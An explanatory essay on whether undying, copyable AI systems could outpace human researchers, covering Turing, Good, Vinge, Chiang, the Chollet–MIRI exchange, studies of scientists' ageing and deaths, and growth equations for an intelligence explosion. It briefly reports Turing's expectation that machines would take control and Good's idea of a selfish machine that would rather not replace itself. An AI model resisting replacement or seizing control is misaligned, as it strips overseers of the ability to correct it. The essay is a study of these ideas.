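# Whether AI systems that do not age or die could outpace human researchers and leave people unable to follow science

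## The claim that undying machines would outstrip us (1951–2000)

Human researchers take two or three decades to learn a field, work in it for a few more, and then retire or die. Their successors have to learn the field from the beginning. A computer program does not age, because it consists of data and an exact copy works as well as the original. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have argued that thinking machines would, partly for this reason, come to produce new and correct results faster than people do. Some added that people would then be unable to follow the machines' findings.

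The mathematician Alan Turing made an early version of this claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He spent most of the talk disputing the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. Towards the end, he supposed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible, and he expected them before long to "outstrip our feeble powers". There would be "no question of the machines dying", and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters had banned machinery for fear of that.

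In the same passage, Turing also predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought the fear mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The difficulty of following the machines was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, though Turing saw it as work for people to do rather than as a disaster.

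Turing's unease did not depend on machines being immortal. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a second warning of Turing's from 1951, in which people keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments and still, "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Machines that people can switch off are hardly undying, but in that passage they humble people by thinking better than they do.

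### Four steps, and three meanings of "follow"

Turing gave the matter a few sentences of a radio talk, and they run several claims together. Taken apart, the claim about science has four steps:

1. AI systems have persistence: they keep their abilities and knowledge without ageing, tiring or dying.
2. Persistence lets them accumulate more skill and knowledge than a human life has room for.
3. This accumulation speeds up science as a whole.
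4. People can then no longer follow the results.

Each step can fail while the earlier ones hold. A printed encyclopaedia persists but does not learn. A weather-forecasting program might improve with every year of records without speeding up chemistry, and even a machine that had absorbed all of chemistry might spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Science could also speed up a great deal without leaving people behind, if the machines produced good explanations as readily as results. The last step would describe something new only if specialists could no longer follow their own fields, since no individual follows all of science even now. A cardiologist, for example, already takes the particle physicist's work on trust.

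People can follow a scientific result in at least three ways, by using it, checking it or understanding it, and aspirin shows that the first two do not require the third. Anyone with a headache can take aspirin without knowing any chemistry. A doctor can check that it works by giving it to some patients and a dummy pill to others, and comparing the two groups. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Researchers then understood the drug well enough to look for new ones that act at the same point. If machines made many discoveries that people could use and check but not understand, medicine might benefit greatly while pharmacology as a human science stood still.

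### Weights, instances and copies

Turing imagined machines as separate objects, each with its own history. The AI systems of the 2020s are built differently, which changes what it would mean for one to die.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses a very large collection of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, though not in a form that a person can simply read. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to do arithmetic on the user's text. Each running copy is called an instance. A company can run thousands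 of instances from the same weights at once, and shutting one down does not change the weights.

Training a second physician takes as long as training the first, but duplicating a trained model takes only as long as copying a large file. The copy has all of the original's abilities and errors. The weights also outlast any particular computer, which is why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later called this kind of computation immortal.

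What an instance of an AI model works out during a task does not automatically enter the model's weights. Somebody has to save it as notes that later instances can read, or train the model further on it. Otherwise the thousandth instance starts with the same knowledge as the first, and the system preserves knowledge without adding to it, much as an encyclopaedia does.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

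The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, tied the claim firmly to science in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that point Good expected "an explosive development in science", far faster than any before. He expected medicine to advance enormously from one month to the next, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

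In the same essay, Good gives a reason for Turing's remark about machines sharpening each other's wits. Human committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow, but Good thought machines could be linked so closely that whether there was one of them or several would become a matter of definition. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, leaving people with devices that were merely very useful for retrieving information, but he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed. One of the volume's editors was less sure and added a bracketed note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

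Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that later writers quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines improve machines at a rising rate, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

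Good thought it more likely than not that the first machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong, as he had been when he predicted 1978. These errors do not affect his argument about what would follow if such a machine were built, but that argument has other weaknesses.

I. J. Good's argument depends on a premise he left unstated. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the design step has to repeat, so that a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at designing AI. A machine might design one better machine, only for the next improvement to be far harder. Whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round has to be worked out with growth equations, because it does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

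Another weakness of Good's definition is that it compares the machine with "any person". Whole professions designed the computers of 1965, drawing on centuries of mathematics and metallurgy. A machine could meet the definition, surpassing every individual engineer alive, and still fall short of what they all achieve together. Good's remarks on communication suggest he might have answered that enough closely linked machines would form a profession of their own, which could be compared with the human one.

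In Organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good estimates that computer components would probably run about a million times faster than those of the brain, but he thinks an ultraintelligent machine would still need to do a vast number of things in parallel. At the time of writing, he still thought people had the advantage in imagination.

### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up the argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

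His case for a sudden change rests on speed. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests possibilities in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would, on this view, be roughly as far ahead of people as people are ahead of other animals.

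Vinge then distinguished speed of thought from quality of thought, which Good had left together. He called a mind of human quality running very fast "weakly superhuman", and imagined one that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, fitting about 19,000 years of thought into a week. "Strong" superhumanity would be a difference in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The example is an equally strong argument against the idea that not dying would be enough to produce such insight, since nobody would expect a dog that lived a thousand years at the ordinary pace to arrive at calculus.

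Vinge supposed that his fast thinker would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also denied that a mind of fixed capacity could live forever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself. To go on indefinitely, it would have to grow. This is a philosophical version of the earlier distinction between persistence and accumulation. Vinge offered no evidence for his figure of a few millennia. His point still holds for any system whose capacity is fixed, though a research system that takes in new data has more to work on than a mind left alone with its memories.

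Vinge also reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their unknowable worlds millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now ran into the unknowable within decades. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world have to be discarded. This is a claim about prediction, and it does not imply that people could not follow machine science, because people who fail to foresee a discovery can still understand it once it arrives. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. Not knowing how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related, that person could not tell from the drawing that the device would cool a house. But they could feel the room cool once it was switched on, and a patient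 teacher could probably convey the missing physics.

This reasoning depends surprisingly little on machines not dying. None of Good's premises mentions lifespan, and his chain of designers would continue even if each machine were scrapped after finishing its successor, so long as the design passed on. He also worried about the opposite case, a selfish machine that would rather not replace itself, and proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead. Vinge's case for a fast thinker depends only on speed, and his case for strongly superhuman minds depends on greater ability. He did expect such minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which is closer to Turing's thought, but that advantage comes from copying and fast communication, not from lifespan.

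Persistence has the more limited effect of removing the need to start over. Each human generation has to relearn what the last one knew, and people have still produced all the science there is, through books, schools and apprenticeship. An undying machine would not have to relearn, and how much faster science would then go depends on how much time and effort relearning takes. That is an empirical question, and Turing, Good and Vinge offered no figures on it.

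### Chiang's metascientists

"Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story that *Nature* printed on 1 June 2000, depicts people who can no longer follow science. Chiang (2000) wrote it as an editorial in a future scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted a report of original research. "Metahumans" have taken over research and share their findings directly from brain to brain through digital neural transfer. Human journals carry only second-hand translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

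Some human scientists have left the field. Others have turned to what the editorial calls hermeneutics, interpreting work they could not have done. They decipher metahuman publications and take metahuman devices apart, hoping to learn the physical principles rather than to manufacture rival products. They also observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert whose neutrino emissions they cannot explain. The portable detector they use for this is itself a metahuman product that they do not understand.

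People in the story can still follow science in two of the three ways. They use metahuman inventions every day and live in an economy of abundance. They can also sometimes check metahuman work, and experiments have confirmed one scholar's decipherment of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. But they no longer understand research at the frontier and have lost hope of contributing to it. The editorial defends continuing human research on the grounds that researchers may notice applications the metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let an adult upgrade gradually to a metahuman mind.

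Chiang's metahumans, however, are people rather than machines. Their parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form, and their lifespan plays no part in the story. Their advantage comes from their mental abilities and how they communicate. The story therefore supports the worry that people could become unable to follow science, but it weakens the idea that immortality would be the cause, since the problem arises among mortals. Chiang did not regard the story as a forecast about computers. In a later *New Yorker* essay, *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, he argued against the intelligence explosion, first imagining the same loop of self-improvement in humans whose I.Q. rose in steps.

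### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher and the creator of the programming library Keras, attacked this line of thought in an essay of 27 November 2017. On his website, he summarizes the essay as saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group known for warning about such an explosion, replied within two weeks, quoting the essay point by point.

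Part of Chollet's case is that intelligence belongs to a whole situation of body, tools, language and other people. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long, and children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He inferred that a superhuman brain set down in the modern world would achieve little more than a clever person alive today. In his view, it takes a civilisation to build an AI system, and no single mind, human or artificial, will build one greater than itself. This argument is directly relevant to Good's phrase "any person", which Good did not examine.

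MIRI replied that needing some experience does not mean needing a great deal of it. Human players had developed Go strategy over many generations, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. This is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. It is weaker evidence about science, because Go has complete rules and a computer can play out a game in moments and determine the winner with certainty, whereas a chemist cannot learn what a new compound does to the liver that way.

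The other part of the case is historical. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet observed that the number of researchers and the computing power available to them had grown exponentially, while understanding had advanced roughly linearly. Physics was not fifty times better understood in 1990 than in 1940. In an AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he attributed this to bottlenecks, since improving one part of a system leaves another part limiting the whole. He does not object to acceleration as such. He said in the same interview that any problem-solving process can go faster, and The Decoder reports that his later research laboratory, Ndea, aims to accelerate science, among other things.

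The straight line is more an impression than a measurement, since understanding of physics has no agreed unit. MIRI cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a refutation, but an economy can grow for a long time on old science. MIRI broadly accepted Chollet's description of the recent history of science and blamed human bureaucracies for it, without offering evidence.

Its better answer is that AI could increase research effort. If Chollet is right, each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, so progress is steady when effort doubles every fifteen years. If copied AI researchers made effort double every year, progress would still be steady but fifteen times as fast, for as long as the doubling could continue. Chollet's pattern therefore allows for machines that outpace people by a wide margin, but it rules out explosive progress from little added effort, because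 each further step would take twice the effort of the one before.

MIRI considered a similar case in AI research, imagining researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology. It guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of fifty. That concedes a good deal to Chollet, since 95 per cent of the extra speed is lost waiting for the rest of the process. Another argument in the same reply does depend on persistence. Chollet had noted that education takes longer as knowledge grows, and MIRI answered that every newborn human has to start from scratch, whereas a machine could copy the knowledge across.

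It is unclear whether copies count as input in the required sense. In May 2024, Chollet said that research does not lack wordy, low-quality papers, and that using language models to produce a hundred times more of them would slow science down (quoted in Willison 2024). A thousand instances that repeat one another's ideas give researchers more to read but add very little new thinking. The reply to Chollet works only if the additional researchers are good and the experiments they need can be run fast enough to keep up with them.

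## What ageing, death and long training cost human science (1953 onward)

A machine that kept its abilities would have a large advantage over human scientists if theirs faded at forty, because most of the profession would be past its best. The advantage is smaller if scientists' abilities last until retirement, since the machine then avoids only the loss of work cut short by death or retirement and the decades each successor spends learning the field. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and sociologists have roughly estimated these losses. Some have also found that a leading figure's death can benefit a field, because other researchers sometimes do better work in it afterwards.

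### Ability and output

The best-known support for the belief in early decline comes from the psychologist Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953). Using histories of science and other fields, he counted how many of the contributions that historians thought important were made at each age. In most sciences the count rose steeply through the twenties, peaked in the thirties and then fell. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018) cites the book for a similar point, that people make most outstanding discoveries before age 45.

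Lehman's counts show when the work appeared, but not why less of it appeared later. A chemist who becomes head of department at 45 may discover less because she spends her days in meetings. Mental decline is an unlikely explanation. Ageing reduces attention, word fluency and other abilities that researchers need, but according to the research reviewed in *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance*, the decline becomes marked only at about 80, when nearly everyone has retired. Even if marked decline began at 60, it could not explain why output peaks in researchers' thirties.

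Comparing older scientists with younger ones also mixes the effects of age with those of generation. Svein Kyvik found that Norwegian scientists published most at 45 to 49 and less afterwards. But Kyvik and Olsen later compared surveys of Norwegian professors from 1982, 1992 and 2001, covering 5,367 people. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) reports their conclusion that the fall might reflect differences between generations. Professors who started work when universities expected fewer papers may keep writing fewer throughout their careers.

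Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, separated ability from output more directly. They used the publication records of 2,887 physicists, along with data on scientists in other fields, to find where each person's most cited paper fell among all their papers in order of publication. Its position was random, so for someone who wrote eighty papers, the most cited one was as likely to be the seventieth as the fifth. Top papers still come early in most careers, simply because scientists usually write more when they are young. A physicist who writes sixty papers in the first half of a forty-year career and twenty in the second has a 75 per cent chance of producing the top paper in the first half.

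In their model, a paper's impact depends partly on luck and partly on the scientist's Q, a number that stays the same throughout their career. Scientists write fewer papers late in their careers, but each paper is as likely as any earlier one to have the most impact. A scientist who retires might therefore have gone on to write their best paper. If they could write as many papers after 65 as before, there would be a one-half chance that the best one would come after 65.

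These results are based on citations, which measure what colleagues noticed, and Q may reflect a scientist's employer, location or gender as well as skill. A constant average could also hide a loss of quickness that experience made up for. The late papers all come from people who were still publishing, so they exclude scientists whose abilities had declined and who had stopped. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that human science loses much because older scientists can no longer think.

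### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, looked for the main loss at the start of researchers' careers. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that every discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before making its own. Newcomers can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower area. Narrow specialists cannot solve broad problems alone, so they have to work in larger teams.

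Jones tested this using US patent records. Over time, inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge, as the theory predicts, but age at first patent hardly differed between fields. This suggests that people who enter a field with more to learn cope mainly by learning a smaller part of it.

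In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. The average age at which they did their celebrated work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones found that it rose because the young were achieving less. The age at which these innovators began to make active contributions moved from about 23 to about 31, while people past early middle age became no more productive. This also counts against a biological explanation of Lehman's curve, since human brains can hardly have changed enough in a century to move the peak.

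The average age at which American researchers with PhDs received their first grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, also rose, from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008). Some of that delay may come from waiting for funding rather than from longer training, since the age at first grant also depends on how many people apply and whom the panels prefer.

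In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) traced specialisation through 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They counted the fields, F, that each scientist had entered by their Nth paper, and fitted the curve F ∼ N^β. A higher exponent β means that a scientist moves into new fields more readily. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65 per cent each time his number of papers doubled. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, whose β is 0.23, the increase was about 17 per cent. In all ten disciplines, the share of new scientists with a high β fell over the century, most sharply in the natural sciences. The burden of knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would a system that rewards scientists for publishing more papers, since specialists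 publish more, and so would supervisors who train students to work as they do.

### A career from 30 to 65

A scientist who reaches the frontier of a field at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. If newcomers need five more years of training and still retire at 65, they have 30 years, about 14 per cent less.

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for persistence. Suppose a scientist starts school at five, learns for 25 years and then does research for 35, which is 58 per cent of those sixty years. A researcher who never needed replacing would train once and could spend all later years on research, doing about 1.7 times as much (60/35) in the same number of years. With five extra years of training the figure becomes 2, and if training lasted until age 50 it would be 4. The value of persistence therefore grows with the burden of knowledge, but at present lengths of training it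 does not quite double the time available for research. A larger multiple has to come from copying, working without sleep or thinking faster.

The sum may understate the loss from longer training because it counts all years equally, although scientists tend to publish most early in their careers and longer training removes early years. It may also overstate the loss, because doctoral students already do a good deal of research, longer training may make the later years better, and people can retire later. A count of years cannot measure the breadth lost when specialists know less of each other's work. The sum also assumes that a successor merely replaces a predecessor, but two studies of scientists' deaths show that this can understate or overstate the loss.

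### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) measured what a scientist's colleagues lose when the scientist dies. It covers 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Their colleagues could not have prepared for such sudden deaths.

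The three economists studied 5,267 pairs, each made up of a star who died and a surviving coauthor. They matched each survivor with a coauthor of a living star who was at a similar career stage and whose output had followed a similar path until then. Comparing how output changed in the two groups cancelled out anything that affected both, such as growing older. After a star's death, the survivors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group and did not recover. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so their combined loss was roughly the whole output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the papers the star never wrote.

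The fall was steeper for coauthors who had worked on topics close to the star's. It was no steeper for coauthors of stars who were well connected at the NIH, though it should have been if the coauthors had mainly lost a patron. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. AI systems that do not die would avoid this loss.

Even then, the economists suggested that for every circle of researchers that shrinks after a death, another might slowly expand to take its place, MIT News reported. This alluded to the claim by Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Earlier tests of Planck's principle had found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

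In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the idea on everyday research. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61. The economists took articles from each scientist's last five years, used software from the medical database PubMed to find others on similar topics, and counted each set of related articles as a subfield. For example, a 1998 article on yeast from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory yielded a subfield of 72 articles. They identified 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist. For comparison, they built 31,142 more around articles by living eminent scientists of similar age, matching the articles by journal, year, number of authors and citations.

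After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their increase had offset the collaborators' decline. The newcomers' output of papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while their output of the least cited papers did not rise. Most of them had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They took up its central questions, but drew on more recent literature and on ideas from elsewhere.

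Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited journals, so they can hardly have kept many people out directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The influx was larger when the star had been more highly cited, which supports this explanation. It also seems to have been smaller when the star's surviving coauthors held influential positions, though that evidence is weaker.

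The study counts papers arriving in a subfield, and the newcomers presumably gave up other work to write them, so it does not show that a star's death increases the total amount of good science. The newcomers also did not overturn what the star had built, since later papers generally kept using the older work as well. But the results do support what Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the abstract of the working-paper version, that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

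### Researchers who never leave

This complicates the argument that persistence helps science. If the mere presence of a leading researcher keeps others out of a field, one that never died might keep them out permanently. The loss would be hard to detect because the missing papers would never have been written.

Studies of living scientists give some reason for concern. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) examined about 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the papers a scholar cites rises by about a month with each year of their career, from eight years at the start of a forty-year career to twelve at the end. A scholar's most cited reference typically dates from just before their own first paper. Older scholars are also more likely to criticise the papers they cite, and their criticism falls disproportionately on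 younger authors. Fields with a larger share of older scholars take up new topics more slowly. A field usually ages before it slows down, but Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause.

In May 2026, *Science* published a later version of this research, covering 12.5 million scientists. The main finding, according to the University of Pittsburgh's news service, Pittwire (2026), is that as scientists age, their papers more often combine existing ideas in new ways and less often replace old ones. This is compatible with what Sinatra and colleagues found about physicists, because a paper that refines an old idea can attract as many citations as one that replaces it.

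To tell the two kinds of paper apart, the researchers used the disruption index. Take the later papers that cite a given paper or the works in its reference list. Let i be the number that cite only the paper itself, j the number that cite both the paper and its references, and k the number that cite only the references. The index is then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper scores high on the disruption index when later papers cite it but not the earlier work it builds on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that citing habits can produce a high score without any new idea. A paper cited by only three later papers, two that cite none of its references and one that does, scores 0.33. When they labelled all the countries in the study's own data, Iraq and Nigeria were the most disruptive, with more than half of their papers scoring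 above zero, while China ranked 66th. They suggest that the index may partly reflect small, poorly funded research systems, or authors who cite local work instead of the international literature.

Larrègue and Gingras also criticised the evidence on retirement, which bears more directly on researchers who never leave. The United States ended compulsory retirement for professors in 1994, and the *Science* study linked this to a shift towards citing older work. Larrègue and Gingras added data from earlier and later years and found that references had been growing older in both the United States and Britain long before 1994, with no visible break in that year. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and their papers do not score higher on the index than American ones. Ending compulsory retirement let thousands of American researchers stay longer, but it had no clear effect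 on either measure.

The link with age itself is firmer than the link with retirement rules. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeats the comparison with several other citation indices, which also fall as careers lengthen. But because all of these indices rely on citations, they show clearly only that older scientists cite differently from younger ones. It is much less certain that older scientists hold science back. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, lists career age and the burden of knowledge among about a dozen proposed causes of a decline in disruptive work and finds none of them definitive.

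The obvious reply on behalf of machines is that their owners can retrain them or replace them, which nobody can do to a professor. Human careers offer some encouragement here. Lin and colleagues found that scientists who kept moving between fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were early in theirs. They were also less attached to the literature of their student days. If people can renew their ideas without a funeral, software probably can too. (This result uses the disputed index as well, and people who like changing fields may differ from specialists in other ways.)

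But retraining does not address every source of entrenchment. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* study, describes intellectual ageing as partly social. He says audiences push well-known scholars back towards the work that made them famous, much as fans ask an ageing musician for the old hits. A successful AI system could face similar pressure from laboratories that had built their methods around it. If thousands of its instances also reviewed papers and grant applications, one set of preferences would apply across whole fields, more widely than any famous scientist's preferences have.

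Replacing an AI model might not bring in new ideas either, if the new model learned from literature that the old one had written or selected. Something similar already happens among people. Pittwire reports that senior scientists, as laboratory heads and reviewers, lead younger colleagues to cite older work. But human leaders eventually die, so newcomers enter their fields whether or not the leaders want them. Somebody would have to notice that an AI system was keeping better ideas out while still producing good results, and then decide to replace it.

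## Whether each discovery makes the next one harder (1995 onward)

A research workforce that never lost anyone to death or retirement would still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s to explain economic growth. Their equations also show when Good's chain of self-improving machines would speed up or slow down.

### Jones's equation

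Around 1990, several economists built models in which growth comes from research, and in which a country with a larger research workforce grows faster indefinitely. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, since their research workforces had grown enormously without a matching rise in growth. Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge) proposed a modified model. Its central equation is

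dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ.

- A is the level of technology, for example the number of transistors that engineers can fit on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- S is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
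- φ (phi) measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Above 0, they help, as the microscope helped biologists. Below 0, they make further progress harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, δ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the exponent φ − 1 is negative, so with a workforce of fixed size, the growth rate falls as A rises. Earlier discoveries may still help, but not enough for each year's gain to grow as fast as the total.

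Suppose φ is 0.5 and technology is initially improving by 2 per cent a year. With a fixed workforce, the first doubling takes about 41 years, the next takes 59 and the one after that takes 83. Each doubling takes longer even if nobody in the workforce ever dies or forgets anything.

Persistence could raise S once, by a factor of about 1.7 on the earlier estimate of the training time it would save. If λ is 0.6, that rise would lift growth from 2 per cent to about 2.75 per cent, but growth would return to 2 per cent within about 27 years. The permanent gain would still be large, because technology would gradually approach a level 1.9 times as high as it would otherwise have reached.

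Persistence might do more than this in two ways. Researchers who kept getting better at their work would have the same effect as a growing S, even if their number stayed the same. The burden of knowledge may also be one reason φ is low, and machines that copied knowledge would avoid that burden. They would still face the other part of the problem, which is that researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. The growth rate alone is not enough to measure the two effects separately.

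In Jones's model, steady growth requires a growing workforce. Over the long run, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of technology, where

r = λ / (1 − φ).

This number, the returns to research, also explains the pattern Chollet described. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, A does too, so progress looks like a straight line when measured in doublings. For human research, the long-run growth rate then depends on population growth, because a country cannot indefinitely increase the share of its people who are scientists.

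### Counting researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for diminishing returns in data from particular industries, products and firms. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They generally calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research effort.

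Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35 per cent a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered the working-paper version. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his coauthors found that research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen about 41-fold.

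The main objection is to this measure's assumption that constant effort should produce constant percentage growth. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million over forty years. If 18 times as many researchers then add 35 per cent a year to that larger total, each adds over 50,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did at the start, which makes chip researchers far more productive in absolute terms.

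The objection is about what the data show, not whether they are accurate. Falling research productivity is evidence that φ is below 1, but not that it is below 0, which is what most people would understand by ideas getting harder to find. Some of the fall may also come from researchers duplicating each other's work rather than from φ. If λ is 0.6, an 18-fold increase in researchers is equivalent to only about a 5.7-fold increase in effort without duplication.

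The same figures for chips also give a high value of r. Since growth was steady, the number of researchers must have risen about as fast as their productivity fell, by roughly 6.8 per cent a year. Transistor density grew by 35 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of density. In the whole US economy, productivity grew by one or two per cent a year while research effort grew by about four, which puts r well below 1. Returns therefore differ greatly between fields, and research productivity can fall steeply even where r is high.

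### When the technology does the research

An improvement in AI software could increase the amount of effort going into AI research, whereas better chips do not increase the number of human chip designers. If engineers make a model twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many instances of it, and those instances can all work on the next improvement.

To put this into Jones's equation, suppose AI systems do all the research and their number is proportional to A, so that S = c · A for some constant c. The equation becomes

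dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ),

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises over time if λ + φ is above 1. For any φ below 1, that is the same as the condition that r = λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. The extra researchers then more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement, and the result is an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, they make up for only part of it, and progress slows down.

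Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If λ is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer. The table compares these cases with a workforce of fixed size, assuming the first doubling takes one year in each.

| Who does the research (φ = 0.5) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Eleventh doubling | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
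|---|---|---|---|
| A workforce of fixed size | 41% longer | 32 years | 75 years |
| AI systems, r = 0.7 | 11% longer | 2.8 years | 17 years |
| AI systems, r = 1.2 | 7% shorter | 6 months | 7.5 years |

Over a thousandfold improvement, whether the technology does its own research matters more than whether r is above or below 1, the subject of much of the debate. With an r of 0.7, the progress of AI systems would slow from the start, but they would still be far ahead of the fixed workforce within a couple of decades.

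If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling time would shrink so quickly that A would reach infinity after about 15 years. No real technology can do that, so r must eventually fall. A computer of a given size can do only so much, however good its software, and at that limit r would be zero. Individual parts of the software may reach their limits sooner. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its capacity, engineers can at most double its efficiency. The equation doesn't show how far away these limits are, because it treats λ and φ as constants.

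### Estimates for AI software

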